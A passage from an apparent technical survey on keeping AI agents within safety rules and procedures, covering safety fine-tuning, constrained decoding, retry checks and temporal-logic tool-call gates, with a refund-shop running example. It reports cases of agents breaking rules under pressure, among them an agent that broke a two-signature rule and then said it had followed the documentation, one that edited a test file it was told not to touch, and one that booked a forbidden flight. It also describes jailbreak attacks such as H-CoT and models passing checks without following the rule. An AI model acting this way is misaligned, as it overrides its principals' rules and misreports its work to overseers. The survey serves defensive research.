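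Yong and Bach's remedy is a small-scale version of this. They mixed examples from STAR-1, a public set of 1,000 samples of reasoning about safety policies, into the 1,000 science and mathematics examples used to train s1.1. As few as 50 STAR-1 examples were enough for the retrained model to refuse over 95% of harmful requests, with no loss on reasoning tests. But about 37% of its safe outputs still contained override sentences, in which the model made excuses for complying before refusing anyway. One would expect this if the training had mainly made the model less compliant and changed its reasoning little.

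### Repairing the faulty step

Mao and colleagues wanted to correct the reasoning itself, and to do so without damaging the model's ability in other subjects. Their method, Chain-of-Guardrail, produces about 14,000 training examples in three steps:

1. The model answers a harmful request. The researchers' software separates its reasoning into the three stages, then a classifier decides whether it contains an override and of which type.
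2. The same model repairs the reasoning, following instructions written for that type of override. In the version called *Safety Recomposition*, it keeps the risk awareness and rewrites the risk analysis and response strategy. In *Safety Backtrack*, it leaves the original reasoning alone and appends a self-check that goes back over the faulty part.
3. The model writes a new answer based on the repaired reasoning, and the researchers fine-tune it on the result.

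Safety Backtrack has an obvious danger. Its training examples still contain the faulty reasoning, and ordinary fine-tuning would teach the model to reproduce it. Mao and colleagues therefore mask those tokens from the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens *t* in the self-check and the final answer.

Here *x* is the request and *y*ₜ is the token at position *t*. The faulty reasoning remains in the context, so the model learns what to write after it, but training does not make the faulty tokens more likely. Removing the mask for Qwen3-8B raised the share of WildJailbreak prompts that got an unsafe answer from 8.0% to 22.4%.

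They compared the method with several others, including fine-tuning on STAR-1 and SafeKey, which strengthens the model's internal safety signals. For Qwen3-32B, the averages over five safety tests and four tests of science, mathematics and programming were:

| Training | Unsafe score (lower is better) | Reasoning score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.81 | 85.77 |
| STAR-1 | 14.88 | 76.95 |
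| SafeKey | 9.61 | 75.00 |
| Safety Backtrack | 9.88 | 83.57 |
| Safety Recomposition | 6.13 | 84.91 |

Safety Recomposition's clearest advantage over SafeKey is in reasoning, where it lowered the model's score by less than one point, compared with more than ten for SafeKey. Its safety advantage is less consistent. On prompts that another language model had rewritten to get past refusals, SafeKey led to fewer unsafe answers (10.4% against 17.1%), and on the smaller Qwen3-8B it had the lowest average rate of unsafe answers of all the methods.

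All five safety tests used harmful prompts, so they do not measure whether the trained models also refuse harmless requests more often. This is a concern because Ri and colleagues found that other training methods with the same aim mostly pushed models towards refusing too much, without making them deliberate more.

### Practising recovery

Training on repaired examples covers only the mistakes in those examples, but a model's mistakes change as it learns. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model on its own current failures. During reinforcement learning, a separate guard model labels each token of the reasoning as safe or unsafe. When two unsafe labels occur in a row, the software cuts the text at the first unsafe token and stores the request with the reasoning up to that point. The model later has to continue from the stored text, and receives a reward of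 1 if it ends with a safe answer and 0 otherwise. New failures replace the oldest ones in the store.

Half of the 3,000 training prompts were harmless, and the model earned the reward on those only if it helped. Qwen3-8B's rate of safe responses on WildJailbreak rose from 56.0% to 95.1%. The same kind of reinforcement learning without the stored failures raised it to 82.8%. The model still helped with 96.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, down from 98.8%, and its score on a mathematics contest rose slightly.

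The method did much worse on a harder attack called H-CoT, which hides the harmful purpose inside text that resembles the model's own harmless reasoning. Two DeepSeek models never recovered from the attack without the training, and recovered 23.5% and 37% of the time with it, far more than with any rival method.

### From harmful requests to skipped steps

The results so far concern requests that a model should refuse. A refund request is usually legitimate, and refusing it fails the customer. The agent should verify the customer's identity before paying, and the right next call depends on which steps it has already completed. Neither Mao and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested their training on procedures, and there is little reason to expect that training an agent to refuse would teach it to call `verify_identity`. Fine-tuning on a score for procedural compliance targets that behaviour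 more directly.

The failure itself does carry over. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models in simulated organisations on 97 tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule. When the rule was in an internal document, the models broke it in 32.2% of runs. This rose to 43.6% when they were told to see the task through and automatically reminded whenever they stopped. When the user stated the same rule in the request, the models broke it in 4.7% of runs without those instructions and reminders, and 8.5% with them.

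The agents had nearly always seen the rule. In a sample of violations that occurred only under this pressure, 98 involved a document, and in 87 of those the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it. The agents most often justified breaking it by citing the user's goal. In one task, a grant payment needed two signatures and had only one. Gemma 4 12B noted that the emergency route was only for re-sending payments that a bank had returned, used it anyway, and reported that it had followed the documentation. When the user's request included the rule, the same model did not break it despite six reminders.

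Similar reasoning appears elsewhere. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a coding agent edited a test file it had been told not to touch, reasoning that the order might be meant for "the normal case". *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning but was forbidden to book flights. When it found that no train was fast enough, it booked a flight "as an exception".

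Jiang and Tang also tried having agents criticise their own plans before acting. GPT-4o's adherence to the rules under pressure was 0.545 without self-review and 0.529 with it. GPT-4o is an old model, and a prompt to reflect is much weaker than training on self-checks, but the result gives little encouragement to anyone hoping an agent will catch its own excuses for breaking the rules.

These tests are designed to make the rule conflict with the task, so they overstate how often an agent would break rules in ordinary use. But the same conflict arises at the refund desk when a customer can't be verified.

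The models in *Unfinished-Bench* also differed widely. Under pressure, gpt-oss-120b broke the document rules in 89.7% of runs and GLM 5.3 in 1.0% (two of 194). Lee and colleagues did not investigate why, but differences in training are a likely reason. GLM 5.3's rate would be low enough for many purposes.

### Why a low rate guarantees no single run

Reinforcement learning raises the average reward over many attempts. It does not rule out any particular attempt, and it gets less and less information from failures as they become rare. Under DeepSeek's group scoring for R1-Zero, 16 attempts that all verify the customer and succeed earn equal rewards, so the model learns nothing from them. Suppose that the shop penalises skipped checks and the agent skips one in 1,000 attempts. The chance that a group of 16 contains a skip is

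1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 1.6%,

so more than 98% of the groups teach the agent nothing about the check. Replaying stored failures, as Self-ReSET does, reduces this problem but only for failures that have already occurred and that the guard model noticed.

Even after safety training, a model can respond safely to a harmful request on one attempt and unsafely on another. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained small models on the safety reasoning of stronger ones and sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt. For many of the prompts on which a model had failed, more than half of its responses were safe. The unsafe responses were closer than the safe ones to what the model would have produced before the safety training, and further reinforcement learning did not eliminate them. These models had at most 14 billion parameters, so their failure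 rates are weak evidence of how often a leading model would fail, but a leading model also samples its responses, so its safety could vary between attempts too.

Testing cannot turn a low rate into a guarantee either. Safety Recomposition reduced Qwen3-32B's unsafe answers on WildJailbreak to 3.2%, or 8 out of 250 prompts. If the shop tested its agent on 250 refund requests and the true violation rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no violations would be (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 1.2%. So even if the shop saw no violations, it could not rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, a rate of about 120 violations in 10,000 refunds. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 runs without a violation.

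Those runs would also have to resemble the requests the agent later receives. After Self-ReSET training, DeepSeek's 8B model gave safe responses to 94.6% of the WildJailbreak prompts but to only 37% of the H-CoT prompts.

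## Constraining the reasoning text while it is being written

*Constrained decoding* can make it impossible for a model to write a forbidden sentence, which training can make rare. Software takes the model's probabilities for the next token, removes every token that would break a formal rule about the text, and draws from the rest. This works only for rules that software can check while the model is still writing.

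### How masking works

Suppose the shop wants its agent to reason about eligibility in a fixed form, first stating the rule that applies and then answering yes or no. A developer can write that form as a simple grammar:

```
Rule: <one sentence>
Eligible: yes | no
```

Software turns the grammar into an automaton, a set of states with permitted moves between them, which keeps track of the text so far. In one state the model is writing the sentence. In a later one, only "yes" or "no" may follow. Each token then takes five steps:

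1. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
2. The software looks up which tokens the current state allows.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and draws a token.
5. The automaton moves to the state that this token leads to.

Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2022), in *Prompting Is Programming*, express the third and fourth steps with a mask. If *p*ᵢ is the model's probability for token *i*, and *m*ᵢ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a forbidden one, the new probability is

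*p*′ᵢ = *m*ᵢ*p*ᵢ / Σⱼ *m*ⱼ*p*ⱼ.

Suppose that after "Eligible:" the model assigns probabilities of 45% to "probably", 30% to "yes", 15% to "the" and 10% to "no". The mask leaves only "yes" and "no", and dividing their probabilities by their sum, 0.4, raises "yes" to 75% and "no" to 25%. The agent can no longer hedge, although "probably" was its most likely next word. The shop could let it express doubt by adding "unsure" to the grammar.

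Rescaling one token at a time can also lead the model into text it would hardly ever write. Imagine that it starts its sentence with "The" 90% of the time and "Returns" 10% of the time. Only 1% of its sentences starting with "The" would satisfy the rest of the grammar, but all of those starting with "Returns" would. Among the sentences that comply,

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 92%

start with "Returns". But the mask permits both words, so the model still starts with "The" 90% of the time, and the software then has to force it through a continuation that it had made very unlikely.

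### Templates for reasoning

Early tools for this include Guidance, from Microsoft Research, and LMQL, from ETH Zurich. Dong and colleagues describe LMQL as developing Guidance's prompt templates into a programming language. An LMQL program mixes fixed text, gaps for the model to fill, constraints on each gap, and ordinary control flow. The developer writes constraints about words, and LMQL translates them into masks over tokens. This saves the developer a lot of work because tokens often don't match words. For example, "seashells" can take three tokens.

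In one example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues ask a model to name an expert who could give the circumference of the earth. Without constraints, GPT-2's answers included "a man named David" and a rambling clause about a geophysics book. The LMQL program limits the name to three words and ends it at a full stop. Across their experiments, LMQL cut the cost of paid models by 26% to 85%, while accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

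The program writes the fixed text itself, so the model cannot leave out a heading. The shop could use a template so that the agent's reasoning always has a part headed "Identity" before the part headed "Eligibility". But the model still fills in the content, as it would in a JSON trace. The eligibility grammar would accept "Rule: Customers may return coats within 30 days. Eligible: yes" even if the coat was delivered 60 days ago. *Harness as an Asset* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example from car design, where a valid data file can still set a speed of 120 km/h in heavy rain. Agent-C and MENTOR instead apply masking to tool calls, where the constrained text is the action itself.

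### Permitting only valid inferences

A more ambitious mask would allow only those reasoning steps that follow logically from what came before. Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*, built one called LogicGuide. The model writes freely until it opens a pair of double square brackets. A theorem prover called Peano then lists everything that the model may write inside them, and the model picks from the list using its own probabilities. After the closing brackets it writes freely again. Formally, the guide is a function

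*g*: *S*\* → *P*(*S*)

from the sequence of bracketed statements so far to the set of statements allowed next.

Within the brackets, the model first translates the problem into logic by naming objects, properties and relations, stating the assumptions and setting a goal. Then it draws inferences. In one problem, the mouse visits the tiger, anything that visits the tiger also visits the mouse, and anything that visits the mouse is blue. Peano allows the model to infer that the mouse visits itself, and then that the mouse is blue. Peano would not have allowed the second inference if the assumptions had not implied it.

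Poesia and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the small open model LLaMA 13B on logic puzzles, including some whose rules contradict common sense. With LogicGuide, the two GPT models reached nearly perfect accuracy on one set of puzzles and improved from chance to about 80% on another. LLaMA improved on some puzzles but did worse on others, often because it translated the assumptions inconsistently.

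The researchers also wrote 60 problems closer to an agent's work, about whether an action on a group's calendar was permissible, obligatory or forbidden. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 80.0% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 66.7% to 78.3%. Current models would probably solve most of these puzzles without help. But the guarantee holds for any model, because every bracketed inference follows from the stated assumptions.

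The model, however, writes those assumptions itself. LogicGuide ensures that they are well formed. Without that constraint, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced malformed logic in 11.5% of 400 problems. But LogicGuide cannot ensure that the assumptions mean the same as the original sentences. Suppose the shop's manual includes the sentence "Sale items are not eligible for a refund", and the model drops the "not". Peano will then certify a refund for every sale coat. Guided models formally derived a wrong answer in only 1.6% of solutions, mostly because of a missing negation, but the puzzles used short, regular sentences. Poesia and colleagues expect trouble with ordinary language, which is often ambiguous.

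More often, a bad translation left the model unable to prove anything. When no inferences remained, LogicGuide wrote "nothing" in the brackets, and in 78% of these cases the model then declined to answer, even though no example had shown this. Without the guide, the models nearly always guessed. For a refund agent, getting stuck is a much better way to fail because a person can take over the case.

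The model can also ignore a valid inference. In one puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly derived from the puzzle's odd rules that Sam, a snake, was a sheep. Outside the brackets, it then objected that this contradicted Sam being a snake, and gave up. An agent could similarly derive "not eligible" inside the brackets, then argue for ignoring it in the next sentence.

LogicGuide also helped with training. A model can easily reach the right answer to a true-or-false question by bad reasoning, so training it on every solution with a right answer teaches it some bad reasoning. When Poesia and colleagues trained LLaMA on its unguided solutions with right answers, it showed no meaningful improvement. Training on all its guided solutions with right answers raised accuracy from 72% to 80% after one round. When they trained it only on solutions in which it had proved the right answer, its accuracy on new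 puzzles reached 86%.

### Sending the model back

Some checks can only run on a complete reasoning step. To check whether the agent cited the return rule for the right product, software has to wait until the sentence is complete and compare it with the order. *DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty et al., 2023) added checks of this kind to DSPy, a framework for building programs out of calls to language models. The developer writes a condition in code and an error message. If the model's output fails the condition, DSPy adds the failed output and the message to the prompt and calls the model again, up to a set number of times.

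When the retries run out, the `Assert` command stops the whole program with an error, while the `Suggest` command logs a warning and moves on to the next step. The shop would need `Assert` for its identity rule. Stopping before the refund keeps the rule intact but delays the customer. If the program stops after the refund but before the log entry, however, the required entry is missing, and something other than the halted program has to write it.

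Retries made GPT-3.5 Turbo much better at passing checks. When it wrote quiz questions, the share in valid JSON rose from 37.6% to 98.8%, although the prompt stated the requirement both with and without retries. When it wrote tweets, the share that obeyed a ban on hashtags rose from 19.8% to 67.6%, but the share that was faithful to the source fell from 79.0% to 70.4%, and overall quality hardly changed. Singhvi and colleagues suspect that fixing one failure sometimes undid the fix for another.

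Retries also give a flawed check more chances to pass something wrong. Suppose that 70% of the agent's attempts cite the right rule and pass, 5% cite the wrong rule but pass anyway, and 25% fail. If the shop hands every failure to a person, 5% of cases go through on the wrong rule. If the agent instead retries until it passes, and its attempts are independent, the share is

0.05 / (0.70 + 0.05) ≈ 6.7%.

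The error message may make this worse by showing the model what the check tests for. The model can then learn, at least for the length of the conversation, to pass the check without following the rule.

According to DSPy's *Output Refinement*, newer versions of DSPy replace both commands with `BestOfN`, which tries up to *N* times, and `Refine`, which also has a model write feedback after a failed attempt. That feedback draws on the check's code, so it can be very precise about what will pass. If no attempt reaches the required score, `BestOfN` returns the best one, so a shop that wants a failed check to stop a refund must test the returned result again.

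### When no answer can pass

Zhang's Convergent AI Agent Framework splits a task among separate model calls and uses Python code to check each result. A reviewing model turns any error into a specific correction, and the next prompt marks as read-only the values that have already passed. Retrying is pointless if the rules contradict each other.

In the main test, a car travelling at 120 km/h enters heavy rain, and the system must choose its speed five seconds later. The car must slow to 55 km/h or less to be able to stop within its sensor range, but it must stay at 84 km/h or more to avoid braking too hard for the traffic behind, so the right response is to report that no speed works. The framework, running on the small model GPT-4o-mini, did so in all 30 runs. The larger GPT-4o, working alone, never did so unless the prompt hinted at a contradiction. With the hint, it succeeded 90% of the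 time. When GPT-4o-mini simply retried after each error message, it mostly alternated between 55 and 84 km/h, and none of its 20 runs ended in a valid answer.

These results can't support the paper's broad claims about reliability. The simple retry loop could not have found a valid speed because none existed. Zhang also ran a solvable version of the task, and the framework solved it in all 20 runs, but always on the first attempt, so there was nothing for the read-only marks to protect. The paper's only other test used a contradictory design for a drug reactor. With only the Python checker as a tool, Claude Opus 4 found the contradiction in all 20 runs, while the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in all 20.

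The tests show that a retry loop needs a way to report that the rules conflict. For example, the shop would need one if its manual promised every refund within 24 hours but the only supervisor who could approve a $240 refund was away for the week.

### Editing the reasoning in place

Retrying a whole step discards text that may have been mostly fine. *Answer Engineering* (Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia, 2026) instead edits the faulty part and lets the model continue from there. An expert writes rules in advance, each with a pattern that triggers it, the stretch of text it covers and some candidate edits. The software monitors the reasoning as the model writes it and can replace a passage, go back to the start of a passage and try other continuations, or insert a sentence that the protocol requires.

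If several edits would satisfy the rules, the software prefers the one the model finds most probable. An edit *c* that starts at token *i* gets the score

*s*(*c*) = log *p*(*c* | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁),

where *x*₁ to *x*ᵢ₋₁ are the tokens before it. The model then continues from the edited text exactly as if it had written that text itself.

The test concerned sudden hearing loss. The protocol calls for urgent steroids when the inner ear or its nerve is damaged (*sensorineural* loss), but not when sound fails to reach the inner ear properly (*conductive* loss). Two tuning-fork tests help tell the two apart. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia generated 1,000 artificial cases of each kind and gave them to Meditron3-8B, a small medical model. An answer counted as correct if it recommended steroids for a sensorineural case or did not recommend them for a conductive case.

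| Method | Sensorineural cases correct | Conductive cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning prompt | 54.5% | 1.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 25.1% | 58.9% |
| Replacing and inserting text only | 33.7% | – |
| Checking complete answers | 39.5% | – |
| Checking and redoing passages only | 40.3% | – |
| All three kinds of edit | 83.5% | 77.9% |

Step-by-step reasoning cut the model's score on the urgent cases by more than half. The full set of edits improved scores on both groups of cases, so the rules did not simply push the model towards steroids. One rule came fairly close to doing so, though. After the model named the condition, the rule inserted a statement that the condition needs urgent treatment.

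In the first row, by the paper's scoring rule, the model without a reasoning prompt recommended steroids in 98.4% of the cases that did not need them and only 54.5% of those that did. Either the model did worse than chance at this task, or the scoring did not work quite as described.

The score also depends only on the final recommendation, so it doesn't measure whether the reasoning followed the procedure. An answer could count as correct even if the reasoning skipped one of the tuning-fork tests or took them in the wrong order.

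Some of the remaining errors occurred because the model often named a diagnosis before looking at the tests, then produced nearly the same sentence again after the software rewrote it. The software made an average of 17 edits per sensorineural case, and those cases took 2.8 times as long as with plain reasoning. In 8.7% of its searches for an acceptable continuation, the software reached its limit on alternatives and continued with the highest-scoring text available, so a rule can trigger correctly without being enforced. The edits also made 26 correct sensorineural answers wrong, while correcting 610.

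A refund agent's reasoning would be harder to edit this way. A pattern can easily match the word "conductive" next to the wrong test result, but descriptions of identity checks have no fixed wording.

### Who can reach the reasoning

All of these methods need access to the text as the model writes it, and masking also needs control over the token probabilities. Poesia and colleagues could run LogicGuide on OpenAI's models because the company's interface let developers raise the scores of chosen tokens enough that the model would pick only from them. Many commercial interfaces now hide or summarise the reasoning and give developers no such control over it. When Zhang tested Claude Opus 4, its thinking arrived in encrypted blocks, so Zhang could report only their length.

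The constraints that companies offer generally apply to the text written after the reasoning. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a feature that makes Claude's responses follow a developer's schema. According to a summary of the documentation on the website *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, the grammar that enforces the schema does not constrain Claude's thinking. The shop could require the visible reply to include the eligibility rule and a yes or no, but the model may already have reached its decision in reasoning text that the shop never sees.

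Developers who run an open model on their own servers can mask or edit its reasoning as they like, but they often prefer to leave it alone. *Structured Outputs For Reasoning Models*, part of the manual for SGLang, a popular program for running such models, explains how to turn off the grammar until the reasoning ends, so that the model can work through a hard problem freely before producing structured output. For developers who rent a model, the tool call is usually the first text they can both read in full and stop from taking effect.

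## Checking each tool call against rules about order

Tool calls, unlike reasoning, have fixed names and typed arguments, so a gate can check each call against the shop's rules before the call takes effect. The gate doesn't read the chain of thought, so it works just as well with models whose developers hide their reasoning.

What the gate does read is the execution trace. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write each step of a trace as

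*c*ᵢ = (*n*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ, *i*),

where *n*ᵢ is the name of the tool, *a*ᵢ the arguments, *r*ᵢ the result and *i* the position in the trace. A rule about order is a condition on a list of such entries, and software reaches the same verdict on the same list every time.

### The refund rules in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic builds these conditions from "and", "or" and "not" plus a few operators about time. Three are enough for the refund procedure:

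- G φ ("globally"): φ holds at every step from here on.
- F φ ("finally"): φ holds at this step or a later one.
- φ W ψ ("weak until"): φ holds at every step before the first one where ψ holds. If ψ never holds, φ must hold to the end.

Let *refund* be true at any step where the agent calls `issue_refund`, *verified* at any step where `verify_identity` returns "verified", and *logged* at any step where the agent calls `log_refund`. The identity rule is then

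¬*refund* W *verified*,

and the logging rule is

G(*refund* → F *logged*).

LTL also has a stronger "until", which requires ψ to happen eventually. If the shop used it, an agent would break the rule by turning away a customer it could not verify.

To enforce the identity rule, the gate only has to remember whether a verification has succeeded. In the first of the two refund traces, one has succeeded at step 1, so the gate lets the refund at step 5 through. In the second trace, it does this:

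```
1. lookup_order(order="A-1097")                    allowed
2. check_eligibility(order="A-1097")               allowed
3. request_approval(order="A-1097", amount=240)    allowed
4. issue_refund(order="A-1097", amount=240)        blocked
```

The agent can now verify the customer and propose the refund again.

The formula mentions only refunds, so by then the agent has already looked up an order for someone it had not verified. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a support agent that disclosed order details to an unauthenticated customer even though a second model was checking its actions against the written policy. The shop can prevent this by adding ¬*lookup* W *verified*, which would block the first call.

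More seriously, once the agent has verified one customer, the formula lets it refund any order, including other customers' orders. Plain LTL uses statements that are either true or false at each step, so it cannot connect the customer in one call with the order in another. Kamath and colleagues therefore use first-order logic, which adds variables, as do Elkoussy and Perez. The shop can then require that, for every order *o*, the agent never refunds *o* before verifying the owner of *o*.

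### What a gate can enforce by blocking

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) showed that every policy software can enforce by monitoring another program as it runs is a *safety property*. In Basin's (2012) summary of the result, this roughly means that nothing bad ever happens during a run. A run that breaks a safety property does so at an identifiable moment. The trace up to that moment is a *bad prefix*, meaning that no continuation could make it comply.

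The identity rule is a safety property, so the gate can enforce it by blocking `issue_refund`. The logging rule is an obligation, and no unfinished run can violate it, because the agent could still write the entry on its next call. The gate therefore has no call to block and can detect a violation only when the run ends.

The shop can get closer to enforcing the logging rule by requiring the agent to get the gate's permission before it ends the task. The gate can enforce "never finish while a refund is unlogged" because it is a prohibition. But the gate still cannot make the agent write the entry. The agent may try other things until it runs out of time, or the server may crash.

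A gate can also check an obligation that has a deadline. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) replaces "eventually" with "within *K* steps". A countdown starts when the obligation arises, stops when the agent meets it, and signals a violation if the steps run out. If the shop required a log entry within three calls of a refund, the gate could block every call except `log_refund` when only one call remained.

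Software that can insert actions as well as block them can enforce more than safety properties. The shop's gate could call `log_refund` itself, since the trace already contains the order number and the amount. This works only when the missing step needs nothing from the model. If the procedure required a written explanation of the refund, the software could not supply it.

### Rules with a trigger and a response

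Developers can also build a gate without any temporal logic. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give each rule a trigger, a condition to check and a response. In their language, the shop's identity rule could look like this:

```
rule @verify_before_refund
trigger issue_refund
check !identity_verified
enforce stop
end
```

Before the agent runs `issue_refund`, AgentSpec checks whether the customer has passed verification. If not, the rule ends the task. A rule can instead have the user inspect the action, run a call that the developer chose in advance, or show the model which rule it is about to break and have it plan a different step. In the paper's example, a request to send $100 to Bob goes through if Bob is a verified family member and otherwise waits for the user to confirm it.

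A rule can also respond to a change in the environment or to the agent finishing its task. The shop could therefore enforce its logging rule by checking for unlogged refunds when the agent finishes and running `log_refund` if it finds one.

AgentSpec has no operators for order, so the developer has to supply `identity_verified` as a Python function that searches the trace for a successful verification. The reliability of each rule about order therefore depends on the code that checks its condition.

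Wang and colleagues tested the system on simulated household robots, among other agents. Without rules, the robot carried out 78.57% of the instructions that would drop or break something and 28.57% of those that would start a fire. With rules, it carried out no hazardous instructions in any of the ten hazard categories, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. Checking a rule took a few milliseconds. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the results show that the system can enforce its rules, but not that the rules would cover hazards nobody had anticipated.

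When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules instead, they caught 87.26% of risky code in a separate test on programming agents. Some of its rules were too narrow, such as one that protected only the configuration files named in its examples. Others were too broad, such as one meant to prevent spills that banned the robot from pouring anything, even water for the houseplants.

### Asking a solver before each call

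Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built, has operators for order in the rule language itself. The main ones are `Before` and `After`, and each has an exact translation into first-order logic. `Before(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂)` means

∀*t*: (*T*ₜ = *P* ∧ φ₁) → ∃*t*′ < *t*: (*T*ₜ′ = *P*′ ∧ φ₂),

where *T*ₜ is the tool called at time *t*. In words, whenever the agent calls *P* under condition φ₁, it must already have called *P*′ under condition φ₂. For the shop, *P* is `issue_refund`, *P*′ is `verify_identity`, and φ₂ requires that the verification succeeded and that the verified customer owns the order. Developers can provide functions that look up facts such as the owner of an order, so the rules aren't limited to what appears in the trace.

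`After` expresses obligations in the same way, with *t*′ > *t*. Its conditions cannot refer to the result of the later call, because that result doesn't exist yet when Agent-C checks the earlier call. So the shop could require the agent to call `log_refund` after a refund, but could not require the `log_refund` call to succeed.

For each proposed call, Agent-C does the following:

1. It adds the call to the trace so far and translates the trace and the rules into one formula.
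2. It passes the formula to Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together.
3. If they can, some continuation of the trace would obey every rule, and the call goes ahead.
4. If they can't, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

The third step checks possible continuations as well as the history. Suppose every refund needs a log entry and nobody may write to the log after the accounts close for the day. A refund after closing time breaks neither rule at that moment, but the agent could never log it, so the solver finds no valid continuation and Agent-C rejects the refund.

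To retry a rejected tool call, the software can resample from the start of the call if the model is open, but must resend the whole prompt if the model is commercial. If no attempt within a set limit produces an acceptable call, the software adds an error message to the model's context. It also runs the solver when the model tries to finish, and the run ends with an error if an obligation is still unmet.

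Kamath and colleagues proved that if a trace obeys the rules and Agent-C then allows a call, the extended trace can still obey them, and that every run that finishes normally does obey them. The proof assumes that no other process changes the tools' data between the check and the call. If someone refunds order A-1097 by hand in that interval, the agent could refund it again.

They tested the system on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. With Agent-C, every model obeyed the rules in 100% of runs. The table gives the rate without it, and the share of tasks that each agent completed without breaking a rule:

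| Model and setting | Obeyed the rules without Agent-C | Completed within the rules without Agent-C | Completed within the rules with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

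The gate mattered most when the customer was malicious. On 17 shop tasks with such a customer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without Agent-C obeyed the rules in 23.5% of runs and did the harm the customer wanted in 29.4%. With Agent-C, it did no such harm in any run. AgentSpec, with the same policies written in its own language, kept Qwen3-32B within the rules on 84.1% of the ordinary shop tasks. Agent-C increased Qwen3-32B's average time per task from 333 seconds to 480.

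Part of the rise in completed tasks comes from the definition of completion, which excludes any task that an agent finished by breaking a rule. The proof already implies 100% compliance, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as designed. It can't show whether the formulas have the same meaning as the written policy.

Two details of the test show how the formula can differ from the shop's policy. The policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", so the agent could send the money to a stranger's card unless the refund tool rejects the call. The policy also requires the customer's explicit confirmation before some actions. Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which the agent calls to record that the customer agreed. The gate can ensure that this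 call comes before those actions, but the model still judges whether the customer agreed.

### Measuring compliance

Agent-C gives each call a yes or a no. Elkoussy and Perez wanted a score as well, so that they could compare agents and train them. In AgentLTL, a procedure is a set of rules κᵢ with weights *w*ᵢ, and the compliance of a trace is

*C* = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all the rules).

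They sort the rules into six layers, so that one kind of mistake doesn't swamp the rest:

| Layer | What it checks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Branching | The agent took the required branch and avoided the forbidden one | 2.0 |
| 2. Given arguments | Arguments that come straight from the prompt are right | 1.5 |
| 3. Sequence | All the required calls appear in the right order | 4.0 |
| 4. Pairs | One particular call comes before another | 3.0 |
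| 5. Counts | The agent made each call the required number of times | 3.0 |
| 6. Exact arguments | All arguments are right, including values from earlier results | 1.0 |

The last layer counts for little because one early slip in arithmetic makes all the later values wrong too.

Suppose that the shop scores its agent on five rules: the full sequence of six calls (weight 4), identity, eligibility and approval each before the refund (3 each), and exactly one log entry (3). The total weight is 16. The trace without the identity check breaks the sequence rule and one pair rule, so

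*C* = 1 − 7/16 ≈ 0.56.

A run that did everything except write the log entry would also score 0.56, although paying a stranger is much worse than a gap in the records. The shop could correct this by giving the identity rule more weight. It would still need a gate, since an agent with an average score of 0.95 may still pay strangers now and then.

For their main test, Elkoussy and Perez used twelve procedure patterns with loops, branches and lists, at five levels of difficulty. The correct solutions took between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools had names like `tool_a` and did simple arithmetic, so an agent could not guess the procedure from the names. Seven models each did 360 runs in each of three settings. In the baseline setting, nothing interfered with the agent.

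Every model did worst on the order of its calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of its baseline runs but passed only 15.3% of the sequence checks. It passed 96.1% of the exact-argument checks and 95.0% of the count checks, so it usually made the right calls with the right values but in the wrong order.

Some of this disorder was probably harmless. Elkoussy and Perez found that models often issued calls together that the procedure told them to make one after another. When two calls only do arithmetic and neither needs the other's result, their order can't affect the answer. A single misplaced call is also enough to fail the sequence check. But an agent that treats order as optional when it doesn't affect the answer could also treat an identity check as optional, because the refund goes through without one.

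The rules can also cover what the agent tells the user. In a separate experiment, agents had to find where a function or class was defined in 16 software projects. AgentLTL checked whether every file and name in the answer appeared in a file that the agent had opened. Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly about half the time, but under the default prompt none of its correct answers passed the check, probably because it was relying on its memory of well-known code. When told more strictly to use only what it had read, it passed more often, but mostly by declining to answer, since an answer that names nothing automatically passes.

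### Warning the agent or ending the run

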